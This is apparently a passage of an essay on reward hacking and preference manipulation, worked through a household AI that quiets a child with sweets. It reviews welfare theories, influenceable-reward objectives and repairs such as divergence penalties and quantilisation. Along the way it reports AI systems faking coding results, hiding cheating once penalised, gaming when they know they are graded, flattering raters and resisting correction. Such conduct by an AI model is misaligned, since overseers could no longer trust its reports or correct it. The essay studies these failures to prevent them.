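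The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, expects the problem to stay manageable. Engineers made flying safe by testing parts, building in redundancy and fixing each fault as they found it, without a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. Decker thinks AI will be similar. Developers have good reason to fix these faults, since nobody wants to pay for a coding agent that fakes its results, and the low rates in Gray Swan's test suggest that some are succeeding.

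Astral Codex Ten's reply is a story in which Decker is enslaved by slow-witted demons and learns to behave because they beat him for every mistake and escape attempt. The demons then plan to make a million copies each of him and his dozen or so friends, and to give them all superhuman strength, confident that the good behaviour will continue. Unlike an aeroplane, a system that has learned to satisfy its graders may behave differently when it is being inspected. A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. METR made the same point in 2025, when it warned that testers would need to look more carefully if blatant cheating disappeared.

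Dung (2023) argues in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* that the problem will get harder as systems become more capable, because faults in current systems are already difficult to predict, detect and fix. OpenAI's latest models had lower rates than o3, which is some evidence against this, though the tests were different and the attack on Hugging Face came in between.

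A more hopeful view is that a system may be safe without fully sharing human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that people should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, and that a firm disposition to reject options such as deceiving or disempowering people matters most for this. That leaves more room for error, since a household system with a poor understanding of nutrition would do limited harm if it always refused to deceive the parent or tamper with the microphone. But the system would have to keep refusing when points were at stake, and Hacker Opus did not always do so once it knew that someone was grading it.

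## Whose good counts, and what if the system changes what people want?

Even a household system that never gamed its reward would have to work out whom to serve. At half past five the child wants a sweet, and the parent, who is on a work call, wants quiet. A sweet gives both what they want. By bedtime the parent will wish the child had eaten dinner. Thirty years later the child, now an adult with many fillings, may wish there had been fewer sweets. If the system is told to do what the user wants, it is unclear which of these wishes counts, since the parent is the user but the child eats the sweet.

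### What is good for the child?

Philosophers use *welfare* to mean what makes a life go well for the person living it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three groups that many philosophers still use. Hedonists think only pleasure and the absence of suffering matter. Desire theorists think a life goes well when people get what they want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

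Hedonists see some good in the sweet, because it tastes good and ends the child's distress. They object to it only because they count the whole of a life, including the later toothache and the hunger at nine o'clock. If someone invented a sweet that harmed neither teeth nor appetite, a hedonist would have little reason to refuse it. Hedonism also seems to recommend the dopamine drip in Gary Marcus's story, which is one reason many philosophers reject hedonism. It doesn't recommend sedating nursing-home residents, though, because a quiet resident may be frightened or feel very little.

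On the simplest desire theory, the child should get the sweet because the child wants it. Most desire theorists avoid this result by counting the desires of a whole lifetime, or only those a person would have if well informed and thinking clearly. The informed version is harder to justify for small children. A three-year-old who understood tooth decay and could weigh later harm against present pleasure would be very unlike a real three-year-old, and it isn't obvious why that imaginary child's wishes should settle what the real one gets.

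An objective-list theorist can point to the child's health, closeness to the parent, and growing ability to cope with disappointment. Most lists also include pleasure, so a sweet at a birthday party is fine. It is hard to decide what belongs on the list and how much each item should count. One parent might include finishing everything on the plate, which another would call a bad habit.

All these theories give reasons against giving a sweet for every cry, though the reasons differ. They also all imply that a hungry child should eat, that someone should find out why a child with earache is crying, and that silence has no value in itself. The parent can therefore reject the microphone's rule without first deciding what welfare is. The theories have different implications in stranger cases, such as the harmless sweet, and in some ordinary ones, such as whether to make a child continue piano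 lessons they hate.

### Grounds for saying no

A system that learns people's goals by watching their behaviour would help a compulsive gambler gamble. The writer Brian Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, uses this example to ask when a carer, human or machine, may refuse what someone seems to want. Christian suggests four possible grounds for refusing, and each has a weakness.

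One reason carers refuse what someone wants is that they have goals of their own. A parent stops a child from pushing a metal object into a socket because the parent doesn't want the child to be electrocuted. Chatbots refuse to help people build bombs because the companies and people who shaped their training object to it. But a parent who hands out sweets to get a quiet evening is also acting on their own goals. A carer's goals explain a refusal, but they justify it only if they are good.

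A carer can also appeal to the person's future self. Christian thinks the grown child will surely be glad to have survived the electrical socket, and may even be grateful for limits on sweets and screen time. But an upbringing shapes the adult who later judges it. A strict household may produce an adult who approves of strictness, and an indulgent one may produce an adult who remembers it fondly despite having bad teeth. If later approval were all that mattered, a carer could succeed by raising someone who was easy to please.

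People's goals often conflict, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) offers one way to rank them. It divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. For example, someone who wants a cigarette may also plan to run a race, think of themselves as an athlete and value self-control, all of which conflict with smoking. A carer might side with the higher goals, but a lasting or abstract aim is not always the wiser one. A teenager's commitment to being thin can do far more harm than a passing wish for a biscuit, and a toddler has hardly any long-term aims to appeal to.

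The remaining option is objective wellbeing, or what is good for people regardless of what they want. It gives the most direct explanation of why a child shouldn't live on sweets. But wellbeing is hard to measure, so a system that pursued it would need another proxy. Christian points out that Netflix knows far more about what people watch than about whether a late night in front of the television was good for them. Pursuing wellbeing also gives the most power to whoever is most confident about how other people should live.

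*Paternalism* means overriding people's wishes for their own good, and it is a serious charge when they are competent adults. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to coerce them, but he explicitly exempted children. Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025) describe a harder case in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on caregiving. An elderly father insists on eating meals that are bad for him, or on staying in a house that may no longer be safe. Unlike a toddler, he can understand the risk and accept it. His carers can serve his health or his own view of his interests, but not both.

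The parent could also order the household system to give the child a sweet. Refusing would protect the child, so it would not be paternalism towards the parent. But it would overrule a person who has the authority to decide and knows the child much better than the system does. The system should probably obey if the order is for a single sweet, but if the child has already had four that evening, it should at least tell the parent.

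### Care that makes itself less necessary

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues mention another aim of care, which is to give people the resources to pursue their own goals. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, Gopnik puts this at the centre of raising children. Parents help someone who can't make decisions become someone who can. They pass on their values, but they also protect a space in which children can experiment and may end up rejecting those values. Gopnik thinks this is useful as well as unavoidable, because each generation grows up in somewhat different circumstances and needs new goals to cope with them.

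Christian reaches a similar view through science fiction. In Ray Bradbury's story "The Veldt" (1950), a family lives in a house that cooks, cleans and ties the children's shoes. The father takes away a machine that paints pictures because he wants his son to learn to paint. The boy protests that he only wants to look, listen and smell. A system rewarded for granting the boy's wishes would score well, because he no longer wants anything it can't provide. Christian concludes that good care must leave people better able to look after themselves and one another.

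By this standard, reading the child a story or offering a choice between a pear and a carrot is better than giving a sweet, because it gives the child some practice in waiting or choosing. But the standard is a poor guide to what a child needs on any particular evening. An exhausted child needs comfort more than practice, and Christian accepts that care for the dying can't aim at independence in the same way. Independence would also be a dangerous reward, because a system that earned points whenever the child managed alone could earn them by withholding help.

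### Are preferences the wrong target?

*Alignment* is the work of making AI systems act as people intend or in line with their values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that most of this work gives preferences too large a role. They describe a "preferentist" approach, which holds that preferences adequately represent what people value, that rational people act to satisfy their preferences, and that a well-behaved AI system satisfies them too.

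Their main objection is that people form preferences from reasons and values, and a preference alone doesn't reveal the reason for it. For example, Alice's choice of vegetables over ice cream didn't reveal whether she enjoyed the vegetables.

A reward function also gives every option a number, so any two options are either ranked or tied. People sometimes can't compare options this way. Someone choosing between a job abroad and staying near a sick parent may find neither option better, yet not think them equal, since a small pay rise wouldn't settle the choice.

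One possible fix is to satisfy *informed* preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more or had thought longer. This helps when the problem is ignorance, since a parent who learned that the child had been skipping dinner would probably stop approving of the sweets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it only a partial solution, because people also change for reasons that have little to do with information, such as taking up a new way of life or adapting their wants to an oppressive or addictive environment. The later person isn't necessarily better informed than the earlier one, so the fix gives no reason to favour either.

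Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't reject reward learning altogether. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or do maths homework, they usually know how they want to trade cost against quality or time against comfort, so a single score can work well. For broader tasks, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to meet standards suited to their roles. A good general assistant would admit when it is unsure what a person wants, help them with hard choices without deciding for them, leave room for their values to develop, and refuse to harm others.

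They argue that chatbot training already works partly like this. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so their choices are evidence about those standards. That seems right, but the old difficulties remain, because a rater who sincerely tries to pick the more helpful answer can still pick the more flattering one.

Writing the standards down creates problems too. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) reports that people asked to describe their values in their own words often use slogans such as "Family Values", which may express loyalty to a political side more than a considered view. It also warns that if anyone can add anything to the text that guides an AI system, people with political or cultural power will try to put their own views into it.

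The household system also has two roles that can conflict. As an assistant, it should follow the parent's instructions, but caring well for the child sometimes means not following them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think everyone affected should negotiate the standards, but a toddler can't take part, so somebody has to speak for the child. The case against treating preferences as the final goal is strong, though it is less clear that role standards would be easier to train on.

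### How giving in can breed outbursts

So far the child has wanted much the same thing every afternoon. But children learn from rewards too, and this can change what they want and how they ask for it. Christian mentions the economist Joshua Gans, who paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet. He soon discovered that she was forcing water on her brother to earn more.

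The psychologist Gerald Patterson and colleagues in Oregon studied moment-to-moment exchanges in families and described how children's aggression can grow out of them (Thomas, 2011, *Coercion Theory*). The Child Mind Institute's *Three Common Parenting Traps* gives an example close to the household's. A child asks for a candy bar, the parent says it is too close to dinner, and the child whines, begs or has a tantrum. If the parent gives in, the child learns that a tantrum brings sweets, and the parent learns that giving in ends the tantrum. The next time the parent says no, the child is likely to protest harder or for longer, and the parent is more tempted to give in early. According to *An emotion-focused extension of coercion theory*, parents and children "train" each other, and over time the parents lose control of the child's aggression.

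According to *A Learning Theory Approach to Attachment Theory*, parents who give in after a fight often show irritation or criticism, so the child gets a sign of rejection along with the sweet. A sweet dispenser never shows irritation, which might spare the child some pain but might also make crying a more attractive way to get sweets.

The evidence supports the general idea better than this application of it. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* (Leijten, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) combined 19 randomised experiments in which parents changed how they responded to their children. Briefly removing a disobedient child from the situation raised observed compliance by 1.72 standard deviations, and briefly ignoring the child raised it by 0.36. So parents' responses do affect behaviour, at least for a while, but most of the experiments lasted a single session and none tested giving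 in. Some resistance is also a healthy sign of growing autonomy, as Leijten and colleagues note, so perfect obedience doesn't prove that a child is well cared for.

Speyer, Hang and colleagues (2022), in *The role of harsh parenting practices in early‐ to middle‐childhood socioemotional development*, followed 14,037 British children at ages three, five and seven. Harsh parenting and children's difficulties reinforced each other within families, as Patterson's account predicts, but the study did not measure whether parents gave in.

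The reason for the crying also matters. Patterson's theory is about children who use unpleasant behaviour to get their way. A child who cries from hunger or pain isn't doing that, so a parent who comforts them isn't giving in. The INSIGHT trial gave no sign that quicker feeding had taught very young babies to fuss. The risk is probably greater for an older child who has worked out what crying gets them.

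### Ten weeks of sweets

To see what different rewards would lead to if sweets did increase distress, suppose the child is upset 5 times in the first week. A sweet ends an episode in 1 minute and comforting ends one in 10, but the number of episodes per week rises by 1 after each week of sweets and falls by 0.5 after each week of comforting.

| | Sweets | Comforting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes in week 1 | 5 | 5 |
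| Episodes in week 10 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Episodes soothed in ten weeks | 95 | 27.5 |
| Minutes of crying in ten weeks | 95 | 275 |
| Minutes of crying in twenty weeks | 290 | 275 |

If the system earns a point for each episode it soothes, it scores 95 points with sweets and 27.5 with comforting, because sweets cause more episodes for it to soothe. The gap widens over a longer period. After twenty weeks, sweets have earned 290 points, while comforting is still at 27.5 because the child stopped having episodes after week 10.

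Over ten weeks, a penalty for each minute of crying also favours sweets, though it seems a much more sensible measure. The child cries for 95 minutes in total if given sweets and 275 if comforted. In the first week, the totals are 5 minutes and 50. From week 9 onwards the comforted child cries less each week than the child given sweets, but the total for sweets doesn't overtake the total for comforting until week 20, when it reaches 290 minutes. A hedonist who looked at only the first ten weeks might choose sweets too, since the child cries for three fewer hours and eats 95 sweets.

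With this penalty, how the system treats the child depends on its time horizon. A system that must choose one response and keep to it will give sweets if it looks ten weeks ahead and comfort the child if it looks twenty weeks ahead. Discounting has a similar effect. If each week counts 10 percent less than the week before, the system will give sweets however far ahead it looks, because the discounted total is 140 minutes with sweets and 207 with comforting. At 5 percent, it will comfort the child, because the total is 238 minutes with comforting and 480 with sweets.

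Penalising the number of episodes would favour comforting from the second week, when the running totals are 9.5 and 11. But it would also reward the system for frightening the child into not crying.

### When the system can change the judge

In the example, distress changes but the way of scoring it stays the same. A person's judgement can also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to allow for this.

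In the usual model, a system in situation *s* takes an action *a*, arrives in situation *s′* and receives a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The reward becomes *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*; θ), and the system's actions can change θ as well as *s*. The same action can therefore have different rewards, depending on which state of mind is used to judge it.

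Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Ordinary Bob gives −100 to each step with conspiracy theories and 10 to each step without them. After one exposure he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 to each step with them and −100 to each step without. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his old self. The total over ten steps depends on whether it is calculated with ordinary Bob's ratings or the conspiracy theorist's.

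| Which Bob judges | System leaves Bob alone | System always shows conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |

Trusting Bob's original judgement seems right in this case, but not if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system met him. The system would then show him conspiracy theories forever and pull him back whenever he drifted away from them.

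Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any manipulation is acceptable if it succeeds |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system may prevent a welcome change of mind, or make the later person miserable |
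| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | The system has no reason to help the person develop better than that, and may still manipulate |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Teaching and therapy become impossible, and often only inaction is left |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Quick manipulation still works, and the system can't plan |
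| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the authority | Somebody has to choose, and serving that version can still turn the person into another |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often only inaction satisfies them all |

ParetoUD, the last of these, considers only policies that are *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that every version of the person would score them at least as highly as the system doing nothing. From these, it selects a policy that no other can improve on for one version of the person without being worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies, because his ordinary self would score any exposure to conspiracy theories below being left alone.

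The objection to initial reward is clearest in a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. He hates being a poet, but the system keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved. Privileging the ambitious Derek's judgement has the same result, and so does natural shifts reward, since Derek would have stayed ambitious if nobody had interfered.

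Two of these objectives resemble common practice, though Carroll and colleagues say the match depends on simplifying assumptions. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. A chatbot trained on ratings is closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. If the answer changed the rater's mind, the rating reflects their new view. The chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by persuading, flattering or hiding information, as well as by being useful.

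### Looking further ahead can help or harm

A longer horizon eventually protects the child from sweets under the penalty for minutes, but Carroll and colleagues show that lengthening the horizon can also lead a system to manipulate people. Some manipulation takes many steps, and a system with a short horizon can't learn to do it. Other manipulation lowers reward at first, so a system will choose it only if it looks far enough ahead to count the later gains. Under real-time reward with a two-step horizon, the system scores 20 by leaving Bob alone and 0 by influencing him. With three steps the totals are 30 and 100, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

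One of their theorems generalises this. Suppose a person has two possible ways of judging, and the system can switch the person from the first to the second but never back. If the highest long-run average score is greater after the switch than without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will make the switch once its horizon is long enough.

A short horizon has the opposite fault. Clickbait gets a click now but loses trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further will mostly avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. The sweets example resembles clickbait when the system is penalised for crying, and is closer to Bob's case when it earns points for soothing. So no horizon is safe in general, and a designer needs to know what kind of harm to expect before choosing one.

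### Good influence and bad influence

People sometimes want others to change them. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want the nudge. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants the trainer to keep nudging her in future, even when she is tired.

The numbers are the same as in Bob's case. Yet many people would think it wrong to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and reasonable to nudge Diana to exercise. An objective that uses only these numbers must either allow both or forbid both. But nudging Diana may be paternalistic, since she might have a good reason to stay on the sofa.

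A fuller description would help to separate the cases. It could record whether the system lied, whether the person understood what was happening, and how easily they could stop. But someone would still have to decide which of these facts make influence legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about people whose moral choices shift over time. A system should give more weight to the later choices if the shift reflects careful thought, but treat the variation as noise if it is random. Choosing the right method therefore requires knowing why the choices changed.

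Refusing to let people change isn't neutral either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that anchoring people to their current values may deprive them of experiences that would have transformed them. Doing this to a child would be absurd, since growing up largely means coming to want different things. Kanwal and Tran add that even asking people what they want can affect the answer, and that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose. They propose judging AI systems by how they influence people's preferences over time, including whether people would endorse the change on reflection and whether it leaves them open to manipulation. This is a better test than whether people end up satisfied, but it still requires value judgements, because a successfully manipulated person may endorse the result.

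Carroll and colleagues suspect that no single objective will be right in every situation, but they are cautiously optimistic. People help friends, pupils and patients in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of a person should decide, and AI systems might learn to do the same.

The most cautious of the eight objectives might suit the household if the child would otherwise be left crying alone. A child who is used to sweets and a child who isn't would both probably prefer a story to that, so reading a story could count as unambiguously desirable. But in this house the parent would hear the crying from the next room and come, and the child may well prefer that to a story from a machine.

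## Can the reward be repaired?

When people catch a learner exploiting a reward, they usually add a rule against that trick and carry on. In *An Economist’s Guide to Potty Training*, Gans describes several years of doing this with his children.

### Sweets, water and training pants

| What the parents rewarded | What the child did | How the parents responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chocolate frog for the elder daughter each time she used the toilet | Sat there for hours, since something was bound to happen eventually | Limited each sitting to half an hour |
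| The same | Held back, so that one visit became two or three | Made her go longer without accidents to earn a frog, then phased out the frogs |
| Sweets for the daughter whenever her younger brother used the potty | Gave him large amounts of water | Ended the arrangement |
| A point for the son each morning his training pants were dry | Threw wet pairs away and put on dry ones | Required the same pair at night and in the morning |
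| A point if that same pair was dry | Took them off at night and wet the bed | Concentrated on having no accidents |

Christian gives the sister's payment as a dollar, but in Gans's own account it was sweets. The son's training pants had pictures that vanished when the pants got wet. After a week of intact pictures, the family celebrated and let him sleep without the pants. He had an accident the next night, and his parents found five used pairs in his bin.

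Each new rule stopped the trick that had prompted it, and both children ended up toilet trained, but the rules were only part of the reason. The daughter came to want proper underpants, and Gans admits that she might have learned without any rewards. The son succeeded some months after his parents stopped focusing on the pants and concentrated on what they wanted. Gans also had advantages that the designer of an AI system may lack, since the tricks were harmless and the evidence was easy to find in a bedroom bin. With their third child, the parents left most of the training to her day care, where the staff had far more practice.

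Christian tells a similar story about the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, who praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs. She emptied the dustpan onto the floor and swept them up again for more praise. A football-playing program did much the same in the 1990s. It received a small reward for taking possession of the ball, so it vibrated against the ball and took possession many times a second. Ng's rule for shaping rewards prevents such loops. If spilling the crumbs loses her as much praise as sweeping them up earns, she gains nothing by doing both.

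Most tricks cannot be fixed this way. Suppose the household's parent deducts 20 points for each sweet, cutting its score from 29 to 9. A story now scores highest, at 24, so the child eats late instead of leaving most of the meal. This is better, but starting dinner still scores only 10. If somebody leaves a tablet within the system's reach, cartoons may replace the stories. A system that can work out what its owner checks may also learn to hide a trick instead of giving it up, as some language models have done when developers penalised cheating.

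### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can instead let the system optimise a proxy reward but penalise it for departing from behaviour that people already trust. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give this idea a firm basis in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some trusted policy, such as ordinary human driving. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting less true reward than the trusted policy achieves.

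Suppose the parent's evenings before the system arrived were divided like this (the figures are invented):

| | Child fed | Child not fed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet evening | 60% | 5% |
| Noisy evening | 15% | 20% |

Quiet was a fair sign that the child had been fed, with a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. The system can now make every evening quiet and earn full points either by feeding the child or by giving sweets and no dinner.

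The penalty depends on the *chi-squared divergence*, written χ², which measures how unusual the new policy's evenings would have been under the old one. If the new policy produces only one kind of evening, χ² equals 1 divided by that kind's share under the old policy, minus 1. Quiet evenings with a fed child give 1/0.6 − 1, or 0.67. Quiet evenings without dinner give 1/0.05 − 1, or 19.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

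true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)),

where *r* is the correlation and each gain is a number of standard deviations under the trusted policy. Going from 65 percent quiet evenings to 100 percent is a proxy gain of 0.73. The penalty (the square root) is 0.68 for feeding the child and 3.66 for sweets, so feeding comes out slightly ahead and sweets come out far behind. For the feeding policy, the formula guarantees that the share of evenings with a fed child rises by at least 3.9 percentage points. It would in fact rise by 25, so the guarantee is cautious.

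The KL penalty that chatbot developers usually apply reacts weakly to rare extremes. In the earlier example of rare but enormous errors, the KL divergence is close to zero, whereas the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

The usual penalty also compares only the actions a system chooses in each situation, not the situations it reaches. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked almost identical to the trusted one, but the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences from the trusted policy in how often the system reaches each situation and takes each action there. They tested this in five settings, measuring the true reward.

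| Setting | Trusted policy | No penalty | Usual KL penalty | New penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Epidemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

With the new penalty, the system did better than the trusted policy every time, whereas without any penalty it always did worse. In insulin dosing, the new penalty brought it close to the −43.4 scored by a system trained on the true reward, but in the epidemic, where that score was −2.65, it remained far below. For chatbots that give a single reply, comparing situations adds nothing to comparing actions, so only the change of divergence made a difference, and it was small.

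These results are for the best penalty strength the researchers tried, which they identified using the true reward. Someone who could measure the true reward in practice would have less need of a proxy. The method also assumes that the trusted policy is good. The household system's behaviour in its first week could not serve as that policy, because sweets quieted the child fastest that week, so higher points went with fewer proper meals. A penalty on unusual behaviour also discourages serving a new vegetable the child would have liked, just as it discourages a new kind of harm.

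### Stopping early and choosing at random

Designers can also limit how hard the system optimises. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in thousands of small simulated worlds with imperfect proxies. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agents optimised the proxy harder.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. Training moves a policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until the policy reaches a limit and has to turn. In the earlier example of ten units of effort, the policy turns at 5 units of calm, when idle effort runs out and the system starts taking effort from nutrition. Their rule stops training when a turn could lower the true reward, given how far that reward might differ from the proxy. If nutrition might matter more to the child than calm, the rule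 stops training at the turn, which is the best point in that example.

The rule prevented the fall in every test but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average. Since most of the original runs showed no fall, much of that loss came from guarding against a fall that would not have happened.

*Quantilisation* limits the choice of actions instead of the amount of training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) presents this proposal by Jessica Taylor with the example of a machine whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser ranks the actions that a trusted source might take by their expected score, then picks at random from, say, the top tenth. No action can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted source, so the expected harm can rise at most tenfold. *Embedded Agency*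 compares this to drawing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe even if nobody knows which apple is rotten.

Suppose the household system has records of 100 evenings run by the parent, who gave sweets on two of them. Both are among the ten quietest evenings, and one is the quietest of all. A quantiliser that copies one of the ten quietest at random gives sweets one evening in five, while a system that always copies the quietest gives them every evening. But if the parent had given sweets on ten or more evenings, all of the ten quietest could be evenings with sweets, in which case quantilisation would offer no protection.

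The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that no method earns more proxy reward than quantilisation for a given limit on how much more likely an action may become. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that quantilisers are still unlikely to be worth using, because they hold a system back on every task, including those where its reward is good. That seems right for a commercial product that competes on ability, but the objection is weaker where a single disaster would outweigh years of slightly better service.

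The same work gives more support to limiting how far ahead training looks. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues trained language models to write tests for a program and then write the program itself. With ordinary training, such a model can learn to write easy tests. In their version, the program's later success didn't affect the reward for the tests. An overseer instead judged whether each step looked sensible, and this kept the model from learning to write easy tests. A household system trained this way would get no reward for next week's extra outbursts, so it would have no incentive to cause them. It would still give a sweet tonight if the parent approved.

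### Allowing for error in the reward

Other repairs treat the reward as an uncertain estimate. The simplest uses an *ensemble* of separately trained reward models and treats their disagreement on a particular case as a warning that none of them can be trusted there.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement within the system with disagreement among the people who rate it. The system divides the estimated value of an action by

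1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ),

where σₘ is the spread of its own estimates, σₕ is the spread of the human ratings, α and β are weights, and λ sets how cautious it is. Suppose the household system values a sweet at 29, with a spread of 1 in its own estimates and 3 in the family's ratings. With λ at 1 and both weights at a half, the sweet's value falls to 29/3, or 9.7. A dinner that everyone values at 10 now wins.

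Singha tested the method in a grid with tempting but harmful squares. In the last 100 rounds, a standard learner visited them about 4,289 times and the cautious learner 274 times. Another comparison in the paper, on a grid of the same size, gives 141 and 10 visits, a similar reduction. In a smaller grid, measuring the disagreement without acting on it cut visits only from 16.2 to 13.5, while discounting by the disagreement brought them close to zero.

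The cautious learner earned far less reward, though, averaging 1.2 in the large grid against 166 for the standard learner. Singha presents this as intended, because most of the standard learner's reward came from the traps. But the cautious learner had learned more about avoiding harm than about doing the task. In the smaller grid, where Singha also reports the true score, its score was still negative, at −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the standard learner.

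The test also favoured the method. Singha used three simulated raters in place of people, and programmed one to be erratic about the traps and another to be mildly attracted to them, so disagreement appeared exactly where the reward was wrong. The method assumes that large errors come with large disagreement, so it does not correct a mistake that all the raters share. In a real family, for example, both parents and all four grandparents may wrongly agree that a sweet does no harm.

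Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the true reward has a given correlation with the proxy under a trusted policy, and don't rely on disagreement. They train the system to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits this assumption. This gives a sharper version of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. For the household evenings, it raises the guaranteed improvement from 3.9 to 4.3 percentage points.

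In tests on the same five settings, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and were competitive on the true reward. They tried an ensemble of reward models only with the chatbot, where it brought limited improvement and did worse in the worst case. They also tried telling the system which features could matter, such as speed and journey time in traffic, but not how much each one mattered. This helped when the list was right, but much of the advantage disappeared when the true reward included a feature missing from the list.

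Somebody still has to choose the correlation. Liu and colleagues picked the value that gave the best worst-case result, which ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. A parent who overestimates the correlation between quiet and dinner gets a guarantee that doesn't hold, while underestimating it produces a system that hardly changes anything.

### The rule as a clue

A system could also treat the parent's rule as a clue to what the parent wanted. Researchers already infer goals from behaviour. Christian describes how a Stanford team watched skilled pilots fly stunts with a radio-controlled helicopter, inferred what they were trying to do, and had the helicopter train itself to perform the stunts. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, which infers what a person wants from the reward they wrote down.

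The system assumes that the designer chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. It then infers which true goals would have made that choice sensible. Suppose the parent wrote the rule before buying the sweet dispenser, when the system could only tell stories, call the parent or start dinner. Rewarding silence was reasonable then, whether the parent wanted silence regardless of the consequences or a child who felt looked after and still ate. The rule is therefore poor evidence about sweets, and a cautious system would avoid the new dispenser or ask the parent about it. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, robots using this method avoided lava even though their designers had never considered it.

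The method works only if the system can recognise that something is new, and the system may avoid harmless novelties too. The method also fails if the designer was careless from the start. For example, a parent who had always owned the dispenser but forgotten about it would seem to have approved of the sweets.

An *assistance game* goes further, because the system keeps learning from the person as it works. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of this approach. The robot's only purpose is to satisfy a person's wishes, but it doesn't know what they are and learns about them from what the person does. Russell says that "what we ask for is evidence for what we really want". Such a robot would have asked Midas whether he also wanted his food and relatives to turn to gold.

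Uncertainty also gives such a robot a reason to let people stop it. Suppose the household system estimates a 70 percent chance that a sweet would be good for the child, worth 10, and a 30 percent chance that it would be bad, worth −10. Giving the sweet without asking is worth 4 on average. If the system asks first and the parent always judges correctly, it gives the sweet only when it would be good, which is worth 7 on average. If the system were certain that the sweet was good, asking would have no benefit.

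The parent doesn't always judge correctly. At 80 percent accuracy, asking is worth 5, which is still better than the 4 from acting alone. At 70 percent, asking is also worth 4. If the system believes a tired parent is less reliable than that, it expects to do better by not asking. So the argument for deference holds only as long as the system thinks people know something it doesn't.

Ryan Carey raised the related objection that a system with mistaken assumptions about people's wishes can become confident in the wrong goal and then resist correction. Systems built on this framework also need an accurate account of how behaviour reflects wishes. Without one, they will misread an exhausted parent's approval of sweets, just as ordinary reward learning does. The framework also doesn't settle whether the system should satisfy the parent or the child. It improves on obeying a fixed rule, but most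 of its support comes from theory and small simulations.

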